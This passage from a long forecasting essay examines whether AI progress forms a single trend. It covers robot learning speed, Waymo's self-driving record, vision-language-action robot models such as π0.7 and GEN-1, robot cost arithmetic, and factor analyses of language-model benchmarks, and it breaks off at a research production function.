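He also pointed out that people rarely learn anything from scratch. An adult can learn to use an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours because they already know a lot about objects and movement. AI systems can draw on videos, simulations and related tasks. If AI turned out to learn physical skills slowly, it could learn research first. People take about 20 years to become researchers, so a system running at ten times human speed might need only two. It could then help solve the remaining problems.

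Sanders agreed with nearly all of this but had doubts about feedback from the real world. Fast practice worked for board games, he argued, because a computer can simulate the game accurately and calculate who won. Self-driving car companies have only imperfect simulations, so they have to send out fleets of cars, and they need test drivers and other staff to judge what the software did wrong. Sanders struggled to imagine how a system would become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children in parallel. He thought AI could get round this by first becoming excellent at AI research and later transferring what it had learned to teaching swimming, without putting children at risk.

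Much of the disagreement depends on R, n and d. Suppose a robot skill needs 10,000 rounds of one hour, with 500 robots in each round. The calendar time is 14 months, as Christiano calculated, but the robots work for five million hours. At the $10 an hour assumed for a robot body in the 0.4% forecast, that costs $50 million, excluding breakages. A company might spend this on warehouse work, where it can copy the skill to every robot it owns, but it would not do so for a trade with a few hundred workers.

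If the result of each attempt takes three months to appear, 10,000 rounds take 2,500 years, no matter how many copies take part. Sanders's worry is justified for such tasks. The 40% depends most on what share of valuable work these tasks make up, which neither Sanders nor Christiano estimated.

### Self-driving cars in 2026

Driving is the main example supporting Sanders's side, and both men had made forecasts about it. In 2017 Christiano's median guess was that the public could hail a self-driving taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023. The actual number was zero or one, depending on the definition. Sanders had predicted that self-driving cars would launch slowly, city by city, and would be taxis long before they were private cars.

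By 2026 self-driving cars worked. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported in February that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need over 10,000 years to go that far. A teenager can learn to drive with dozens of hours of practice.

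That comparison exaggerates the gap. Waymo drove most of those miles to serve customers, after its software could already drive, and the teenager has had 16 years to learn how people and objects move. Many of the miles were still useful, because a company also has to find out whether its cars are safe. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same death rate, its chance of driving m hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−m), which falls to about 5% at m = 3. So a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death before its owner can be 95% confident that it has a lower death rate than human drivers. A larger fleet can drive those miles sooner, but it needs just as many. Data on less serious crashes can give an earlier indication, and so can simulation, to the extent that the company has checked it against real roads.

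The record of self-driving cars therefore supports Sanders's view that real-world learning was slow up to 2023, and Christiano's view that developers would solve the problem anyway. Expansion to new cities should be more informative. Sanders said in 2023 that he would become much more optimistic about AGI if self-driving cars could quickly learn to drive in places with new signs and rules, and so spread rapidly across countries. In early 2026 Waymo was preparing to open in more than 20 further cities, including London and Tokyo. The time and local driving that each new city requires would measure sample efficiency fairly directly, though permits and the supply of cars also affect the pace.

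### Where compute can replace experience

Compute replaces experience most completely when a program can both simulate a task and check the result, as with Go, contest mathematics and much of programming. Developers can then use compute to generate samples. Forecasts for these skills hardly need a separate step for learning speed, because it follows from algorithms and compute.

When the supply of data is fixed, more compute can get more out of it, but the extra compute needed is large and the gains are limited. The ensemble experiments reduced the data needed by a factor of 4 to 13. That would matter a great deal to a developer running out of web text. It is still small compared with the factor of 20,000 or more between a language model and a child, although that gap covers much more than grammar.

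More computation cannot supply a fact about the world that is missing from the data and that no simulation contains. If nobody knows how a new drug affects the liver after five years of use, a bigger ensemble will not reveal it. AI systems that reason better can still choose more informative trials and so need fewer rounds. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that AI systems are improving at this when feedback is immediate, but nobody has shown a comparable gain when feedback takes months.

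On this evidence, 40% looks much too low for computer work that can be marked quickly and reliably. It is easier to defend for the contest's target, which includes nearly all valuable work, because the outcome then depends on the tasks that are slowest to learn.

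## Does progress in language models carry over to robots?

Engineers now commonly build robot controllers by taking a language model trained on text and images from the web and training it further to output movements. The 2023 comment that described AI progress as a single trend included better robotic control. This practice is the most direct way the comment could be right, because each better language model could then make a better robot. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the narrower claim that language models help robots a great deal in working out what to do, but much less in moving well.

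### From words to movements

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and outputs text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics start-up. The model combines Gemma 3, a VLM from Google with 4 billion parameters, with a network of 860 million parameters called the action expert, which turns Gemma's internal values into motor commands.

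The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a plan of 50 small movements, which take one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then the model plans again from new pictures.

VLAs learn mainly from demonstrations, which people record by steering a robot by remote control. Training adjusts the parameters to maximise the average of

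log π(a | o, c),

where a is the next stretch of recorded movement, o is what the robot has just sensed, c is the instruction and any other context, and π is the probability that the model gives to a. A language model learns in much the same way, with the next word in place of a. π0.7 also learned from videos of people and from earlier models' attempts, including failures. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes helped it to learn from the bad attempts without copying them.

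A robot can't wait long for its next command. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, and a huge model that reasons for several seconds would be too slow. Some companies therefore use two models. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a reasoning model makes plans and a VLA turns them into movement. Humanoid robots may need a third system to stay upright. In *CLIFT* (2026), a small VLA from Google set targets for a humanoid's arms, hands and walking speed, while a separate controller kept its balance.

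Better language models could therefore help robots in two places: as the base of the VLA, or as the planner that instructs it.

### Swapping the base model

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the base matters by comparing nine open-weight VLMs and keeping everything else the same. They gave each VLM the same kind of small output network, which added less than 1% to its parameters, and trained them all on the same demonstrations. They tested the resulting models in three simulators. In Calvin, the robot attempts five tasks in a row in a scene with unfamiliar colours. In SimplerEnv, it picks up and stacks objects, and in Libero-Long, it does longer tasks on a fixed table.

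| Base model | Parameters | Calvin (tasks done out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60% | 55% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL, smallest | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL, largest | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 45% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8.3 billion | 4.06 | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B without pretraining | 8.3 billion | 1.77 | 18% | – |

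Pretraining on images and text matters for robot control. The three models that the team retrained from scratch completed fewer than half as many tasks in Calvin, and about a third as many in SimplerEnv, as their pretrained versions. But a better VLM did not reliably make a better robot controller. The correlation between a base model's general ability, mostly measured by standard VLM tests, and its success at controlling a robot was 0.84 in Calvin, −0.36 in SimplerEnv and −0.19 in Libero-Long. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, came last in Calvin and first in SimplerEnv.

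Nine models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% interval for SimplerEnv runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.4, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. The strong correlation in Calvin also depends heavily on the gap between Alibaba's six Qwen models and the other three, whose general ability the team could only approximate. Among the four Qwen3 models, the smallest did best in Calvin, although the largest has about fifteen times as many parameters.

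Teaching the base model about physical space did not help either. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL on several sets of questions about distances, positions and robot actions. One set improved its answers to such questions by 60%, but the robot controller built from it completed slightly fewer tasks than one built from the original model (3.76 instead of 3.86).

Vision seems to be the weak point. When Zhang and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes images, so that robot training could not change it, performance dropped sharply. Freezing the part that represents words made almost no difference. They also trained a Qwen3 model to predict real robots' movements before building the controller. Success in SimplerEnv rose from 28% to 46% when this training could change the image part, even with that part frozen afterwards, but stayed at 28% when it could change only the language part.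 This makes sense, because a robot needs to know where a mug's handle is to within a few millimetres to pick it up, while someone can describe the mug without knowing that.

So a VLA needs a competent base model, but a more capable one doesn't reliably help beyond that point. All these tests took place in simulation, with fairly small models and without the huge robot datasets that companies now collect. The link between the base model's capability and the robot's performance could be stronger for frontier models or with more data.

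### Language models as planners

Progress in language models helps more directly when the model plans and a separate system moves the robot. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares four vision-language models in one simulated system. On the first task, success rose from 80% with LLaVA-v1.5, a small open model, to 94% with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. On another task, it rose from 69% to 92%.

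*World Action Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a general-purpose VLM previews each movement, revises it if necessary, and looks again after the robot has moved. The system succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on a simulated benchmark without any retraining of the VLM. Its remaining weaknesses came partly from the VLM's trouble combining views from several cameras, so swapping in a better VLM should improve the system. The same kind of distillation that makes language models cheaper also helped a much smaller model, whose success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 1.7% to 43.3% after training on records of the system at work.

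The same models do badly when they have to choose exact movements. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), VLMs that directly predicted positions for the robot's gripper failed in most episodes. Switching to Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and letting it reason at length did not solve the problem. The VLMs succeeded far more often when they gave a VLA short instructions, especially if they also marked the target on the image. Frontier models had another advantage in unfamiliar settings, where they could write code to measure the scene in 3D and then call ready-made movements.

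This may partly be a problem of how information is presented to the model. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports that ordinary VLMs can handle some objects without robot training if software shows in the camera image how the robot's tool can move. But *MotorMind* (2026) reports that general-purpose VLMs used as planners still misjudge whether the last action helped and whether a step is finished.

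### Half a million hours of practice

Language models had the web to learn from, but there was no comparable store of movements. The robotics company Generalist has been building one. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports that the company had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 a week. It found a scaling law like those for language models:

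L(D) = (D_c / D)^α.

L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about a fifth. L doesn't measure whether a robot finishes a task, but real robots also succeeded more often after more pretraining. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 7 billion kept improving, so model size may matter more with this much data than it did in VLM4VLA.

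Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, describes a successor trained on more than 500,000 hours of data from people who wore recording devices while they worked. The company then used about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

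These are the company's own figures, for tasks it chose, and it says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. GEN-1 also folded 200 boxes in a row without help. With a success rate of exactly 99%, a run that long would happen only 13% of the time, so either the true rate is higher or the company showed a lucky run. Even at 99%, GEN-1 would fail about once every 20 minutes of folding, since it folds a box in about 12 seconds.

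Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on these recordings, apparently without using knowledge from any language model. This shows that robot control can improve quickly without a better language model. But GEN-1 uses the same combination of large networks, pretraining and reinforcement learning as language models, and it needs similar chips. That is evidence that progress in the two fields has a common cause.

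Collecting robot data also takes time. At 10,000 hours a week, going from 500,000 hours to 5 million would take almost nine years. Generalist said that collection was accelerating, so it should take less time than that, but each further tenfold increase requires many more people wearing recording devices. More data may still bring large gains. A person awake for 16 hours a day has about 117,000 waking hours by the age of 20, so GEN-1 has learned from roughly four 20-year-olds' worth of experience. Language models, by comparison, read many thousands of times as many words as a child hears.

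The variety of a robot model's training data matters as well as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse at simple tasks it had not been trained on. Removing a random fifth did much less harm.

### Unfamiliar homes and unfamiliar tasks

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill, and π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks the model had practised, and 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also say that, with so much training data, it is hard to be sure a task is new.

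Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's shorter account, describes a test in which staff told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot made some progress after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when someone talked it through the steps. The team then used these spoken instructions to train a planner, without recording any new movements, and the robot could do the job alone. A search of the training data found only two of the company's own recordings with an air fryer, both showing a robot closing one, and some footage from a public dataset. General knowledge from the web probably helped too.

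The same work offers some evidence that progress in image generation carries over to robots. π0.7 can use a separate model that draws a picture of the scene as it should look a few seconds later. That model learned from web images and videos, and its pictures helped the robot follow unusual instructions. They were essential when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what it had practised.

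Tests by outsiders are scarcer and cover older models. *TAO-DA* (2026) retrained two well-known models on its own humanoid robot and ran 20 trials for most tasks. On one-armed tasks, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, averaged 80.5%, and GR00T N1.5, from the chip company Nvidia, averaged 82.0%. These scores are unlikely to be inflated, because the paper was promoting a competing model, which reached 88.4%. In *EATR-Stereo* (2026), a humanoid had to walk to a bottle and handle it. The best system, again the paper's own, finished 12 of 20 attempts. It completed 90% of the stages when the bottle was placed as in the demonstrations, and 70% when it was somewhere new.

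Small changes to a scene can make a robot model fail much more often. In *Z-sight* (2026), a vision-language-action model from Xiaomi succeeded 63% of the time on a simulated benchmark with tidy scenes, but only 18% of the time when the scenes varied at random. Many robot models still have something close to the problem a language model would have if it could answer a question only in its original wording.

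Robot tasks are also short. Google DeepMind (2026) advertises plans that last several minutes, and Physical Intelligence announced tasks of more than ten minutes in March 2026. By then, the best software agents were completing tasks that take skilled people hours. But robots were improving fast from a low base. If Generalist's figures are right, the average failure rate on its three tasks fell from 36% to 1% in five months.

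### The body

Almost all of this progress is in control. The robots in the π0.7 experiments have simple two-fingered grippers, and the model receives camera images and joint positions but no touch data. Better hands exist. According to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026), the new VLA can control a five-fingered hand that moves in 22 independent ways, which is close to a human hand. But DeepMind's own results show that its robots are slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, as The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* points out. It's hard to tell from these results how much of the clumsiness comes from the hand and how much from the software.

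Price and durability belong together, because a cheap robot that wears out quickly is not cheap. If a body costs P, lasts L hours and works at a fraction s of a person's speed, its cost for each hour of human-equivalent work is

P / (L × s).

A $200,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours and works at human speed costs $10 an hour, the figure in the 0.4% forecast. So does a $20,000 robot that lasts 2,000 hours. If either works at a third of human speed, the work a human does in an hour costs $30, which exceeds the forecast's $25 limit even before the cost of computation.

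Better control can therefore make up for an expensive body by making the robot faster. Generalist says that GEN-1 folds a box 2.8 times as fast as the previous best models. If the hardware costs the same, the body's cost per box falls by nearly two thirds. But good software can't supply strength or a missing sense, and it isn't evidence that a robot will last. Generalist's demonstrations ran for hours, while 20,000 hours is more than two years of nonstop work.

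Factory output changes even more slowly. Factories worldwide have been installing roughly half a million industrial robots a year, mostly arms fixed in one place. At that rate, it would take about 23 years to install enough robots to replace 1% of the world's workers, or about 35 million people, if each robot did the work of three. Car makers build more than 80 million vehicles a year, so much larger volumes are possible, but manufacturers would have to build the factories first, and better software speeds up that construction only indirectly.

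### Why are remote-controlled robots rare?

In 2023, Christiano thought that better AI could make up for a worse robot body. With AI at about human level, he thought humanoid robots would be good enough for AI to transform the economy even if they cost millions of dollars each. Sanders replied that human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and are full of sensors. As evidence that existing robots fall short, he said companies rarely hire people to operate them remotely, even at $1 an hour.

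The operators' low wage doesn't help much if the robot is expensive and the work is slow. Suppose the operator costs $1 an hour, the robot costs $10 an hour, and together they work at a third of human speed. An hour's worth of human work then costs $33, so the company would do better to hire a local worker. An AI that cost $4 an hour and ran the same robot at full speed would bring this down to $14. Remote operation could therefore be rare even if the robot were good enough.

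The remote link probably slows people down. Generalist notes that operators can't feel what the robot touches, see the scene poorly and face delays. Software that runs on the robot can avoid most of the delay, and GEN-1 learned to work faster than the demonstrations it was trained on. This supports Christiano's view, because existing machines could do more than their human operators had been getting out of them.

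Physical Intelligence asked ten of its best operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that none of them had used for this before. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7, which had no recordings of these arms folding laundry, succeeded 80% of the time. The operators were intelligent people who knew the task well, so their failures support Sanders's view that a human-level mind isn't enough by itself. But these were first attempts, and the operators would probably have improved with practice.

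Commercial use in 2026 can't yet show whether progress in language models carries over to robots. Physical Intelligence (2026) wrote in February that companies building robots still had no ready-made models to rely on, as app developers do, and it opened a test version of such a service only in October. Two of its researchers argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence, not of good hardware, has held robotics back. They have a financial interest in that view, since their company sells the models and Sequoia is one of its investors. Still, the results on folding and packing support that view for this kind of work, because the gains came mainly from better models. Sanders's doubts about robot bodies remain reasonable for plumbing or nursing, where touch, strength and reliability matter more.

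### Which parts of robotics keep their own pace

Understanding instructions, recognising objects and planning are closely tied to progress in language models, because a robot maker can improve them almost at once by installing a better vision-language model. Movement is less closely tied to that progress. It benefits from the same methods, chips and investment, but each advance also needs recordings of physical work, which a better language model can't replace. Movement could therefore improve as quickly as language models for a while, then fall behind if data collection slowed, or catch up if robots began to collect useful data by themselves.

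Robot bodies are the part that depends least on progress in language models, although faster control makes them cheaper to use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave cheap, good robots a 60% chance, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and that estimate covers both control and bodies. If affordable AI could already learn almost any task faster than people do, good control would be very likely. Most of the remaining doubt would be about hands, durability and how many robots factories could build by 2043.

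## Do AI abilities rise together when they are measured together?

Progress in robots and language models is hard to compare because researchers test them differently. Language models are easier to compare with one another because researchers give many of them the same tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. This is good evidence of co-movement among these abilities, the weakest of the three senses in which AI progress could be one trend.

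### One component from four tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" behind the pattern. Researchers use factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of this idea, to look for a few underlying quantities that account for many correlated scores. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, is easiest to explain with an invented table.

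| Model | Maths | Science | Coding | Computer use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 23 | 35 | 33 | 30 |
| B | 43 | 53 | 35 | 29 | 40 |
| C | 54 | 46 | 42 | 58 | 50 |
| D | 47 | 57 | 71 | 65 | 60 |
| E | 77 | 71 | 67 | 65 | 70 |

The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. Here the weights are equal, so the component ranks the models exactly as the average does.

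Suppose we replace each model's scores with its average, so that model A gets 30 on every test. The mean of every test is 50, and the squared distances of the 20 real scores from 50 add up to 4,976. With the averages, the total is 4,000, which is 80% of 4,976. In this sense, the first component "explains 80% of the variance". The second component explains another 13% and separates models that are relatively good at maths and science, such as B, from those that are relatively good at coding and computer use, such as D.

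The 80% figure describes this set of models and tests, and a different set could give a different figure. The calculation also doesn't show why the scores are correlated. Psychologists still argue about whether general intelligence in people causes such correlations or is only a convenient summary of them.

### How many factors?

Early studies of language models disagreed on this. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a few dimensions were enough to describe the performance of about 100 public models. Families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into ability.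 The researchers could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests that weren't agent tasks.

Later studies mostly found one large factor. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed models released from 2019 to 2025 and compared the results with those of an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger sample than Krakauer's. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, used a more varied set of tests.

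| Study | Data | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, on tests created since 2023 | About 50% |

For comparison, the first component of a set of human mental tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer's 90% comes from the smallest sample and the fewest tests. Epoch AI's lower figure is probably more useful for forecasting, because its tests include long tasks and images as well as questions with short answers. But many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from the scores of similar models.

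Epoch AI's second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's follow-up, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found that most generations of Claude were better at software than their general ability would suggest. Claude's weakness in mathematics seemed to be shrinking.

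Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers build more specialised systems. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. The last figure comes from only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would often give a first component that explains about as much of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

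He also removed the general factor and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden under the general factor, but much of the pattern follows from arithmetic. Because the five tests have nearly equal weights, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others, which forces the remaining correlations to average about −1/4 even if no developer specialises.

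### Putting models and tests on one scale

Most models have taken only a few of the available tests, and old tests become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks. To compare models across many years, Ho and colleagues therefore used overlaps between tests in their 2025 work on a common capability scale. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

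C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

For example, suppose two tests have α = 2, and the easy one has difficulty 1 and the hard one difficulty 3. A model of capability 2 gets 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. A model of capability 3 gets 98% and 50%. Scores from models that took both tests show how much harder the second one is. This puts an old model that took only the easy test on the same scale as a new model that took only the hard one.

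The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI continuously updates a version of this fit, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and says it now uses 41 benchmarks. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index is one-dimensional by assumption, because each model has the same C_m on every benchmark. If coding and vision were unrelated skills, the procedure would still give each model one number, and a chart of the best models could still rise smoothly. The evidence for a single dimension comes from how well the formula predicts individual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. It also predicts the length of the software tasks that models can complete, with an R² of 0.85. There are clear exceptions. For example,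 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken.

The choice of tests can therefore change the measured trend. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong programming skills. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the model on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic includes more programming and agent tasks. If all the tests measured a single general ability, both versions would have shown much the same progress.

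Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, but these can't show whether the two improve at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so their long-run agreement results from the scaling.

### Time horizons in different fields

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, measures AI ability in more natural units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR first measured this for software and research tasks, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses published results to extend the comparison to other fields.

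| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use here means operating websites and programs through their ordinary interface. Its horizon was far shorter but growing about as fast, so it lagged by a roughly constant time. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap equals 5.6 doublings, or not quite two years, which is close to METR's estimate of about two years. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. Researchers who examined 550 failures in one of the two benchmarks found such clicks in more than three quarters of them. The models often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place.

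Driving shows a real difference in growth rates. METR counted an hour of driving without a human takeover as success on an hour-long task, and estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about 0.6 times a year. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in five years, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. The Tesla data come partly from drivers' own reports, and people may use the system mainly on easy roads. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, so the field as a whole may have improved faster than Tesla did.

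Growth rates described as "similar" can also produce very different results. A horizon that doubles every two months grows about a million times as much in five years as one that doubles every six. METR warns that the estimate for any single benchmark is noisy. For many tests it had only overall scores, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It estimated the lengths of one set of mathematics problems from 28 that a METR researcher tried himself. METR still maintains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that other fields show similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

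### Any two rising series correlate

Two abilities can be highly correlated even when they improve at different rates. The horizons of Tesla's driving and of software agents have both risen roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and any two rising straight lines have a correlation of 1, whatever their slopes. A forecaster who saw only the correlation would conclude that driving and programming move together, even though the gap between them widens every year.

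The same problem affects comparisons between models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was almost as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). But GPT-2, from 2019, is worse than a 2025 model at everything, and Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

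A better method compares how far each score is above or below the trend. Suppose the five models in the invented table came out one year apart. Scores on each test then rise by an average of 10 points a year. Model D is 13 points below that trend in maths and 3 below in science, but 11 above it in coding and 5 above it in computer use. For each of the five models, these four differences add up to zero. The component that explained 80% of the variance therefore reflected only the passage of time. Knowing that a model did unusually well on one test for its year would not help predict which of its other scores would be high.

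Real models do much better on this test. Krakauer fitted a straight line over time to the scores on each of his five tests, then compared how far models fell above or below each line. All ten correlations between these differences were positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. A model that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tended to be unusually good at science and programming. The sample is small, at nineteen models, but this is the most useful evidence in these studies that abilities move together for some reason besides the date.

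The scores may rise together because of scale. Llama 2 70B Chat came out four months after GPT-4 but had the lowest general score of the nineteen, probably because GPT-4 was trained with far more compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises both factor models and observational scaling laws for mistaking a model's scale for a capability. If most of the shared factor is scale, the studies show that greater scale raises many scores at once, but not that an advance in one skill produces an advance in another.

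Epoch AI's late-2025 analysis describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve all of them at once. Anthropic concentrated on programming, and its Claude models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics, which is weak evidence for the contingent world. Heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though such training may also improve other skills. In the contingent world, abilities would stop rising together if developers could no longer afford to work on all of them.

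A new test of some unusual skill could help tell the two worlds apart. If models did well on it in proportion to their general ability, even though nobody had trained them for it, the deep world would look more likely. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Developers also aim at the same well-known benchmarks, which pushes scores on those benchmarks up together. METR raises the possibility that researchers mostly publish benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would leave slow fields out of the comparison.

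### One line, different engines

If AI abilities rise together, measures of them should speed up at about the same time, and several did. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including an index built from mathematics tests.

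This is still only one event, and the measures overlap because the general index includes mathematics tests. When Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of a step on the index, much as they do for IQ. A bend in the line can therefore come partly from how researchers built the scale.

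The acceleration probably happened because developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Before that, much of the progress came from larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Yet Ho and colleagues calculate that a straight line drawn through the frontier up to September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year. The source of progress had changed by then, since every model that set a record in that year was a reasoning model.

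The two sources of progress have different limits. Larger pre-training runs need more chips and text, while longer reasoning also raises the cost of every answer. The index does not include price or speed, so a 5-point gain counts the same whether or not the model used ten times as many tokens to get it. If reasoning stopped bringing gains, the past smoothness of the line would not show whether another source of progress was ready to replace it.

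### Which parts of the forecast move together

These results suggest that language models' abilities in work done on a computer rise together. A forecaster should not multiply the probabilities of progress in mathematics, science questions and programming as if they were nearly independent, because a model that is far ahead in one is usually ahead in the others. Computer use follows the same trend, perhaps two years behind on the 2025 figures. Tesla's record suggests that physical tasks may not keep the same pace.

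Most of the five technical steps in the 0.4% forecast are absent from the data. The capabilities index doesn't measure how much text a model needed to learn a skill, how much energy it used, what an hour of its work costs, or anything about robot bodies. The closest evidence on robots is the comparison of nine vision-language models as robot controllers, which gave mixed results.

Testing whether these kinds of progress move together would require yearly figures for training efficiency, inference prices, sample efficiency and robot performance over the same period. Even ten years of data would be a weak test, because with ten yearly changes in each of two series, their correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A real but moderate link between, say, cheaper inference and better robots could easily go undetected, so a forecaster has to rely more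 on evidence about what causes each kind of progress.

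## What produces better algorithms: researchers, chips or AI itself?

Better training methods, cheaper inference and better robot control all come from research. Research needs people to come up with ideas and chips to test them, and AI systems now do some of the work. If all these fields depend on the same people, chips and AI systems, their progress has a common cause, and a shortage of any one input could slow them all.

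Experiment compute is the compute that developers use to try out ideas, rather than to train or serve a final model. It makes up most of their research and development compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

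### Ten times the labour, the same chips

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into a rate of discovery. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

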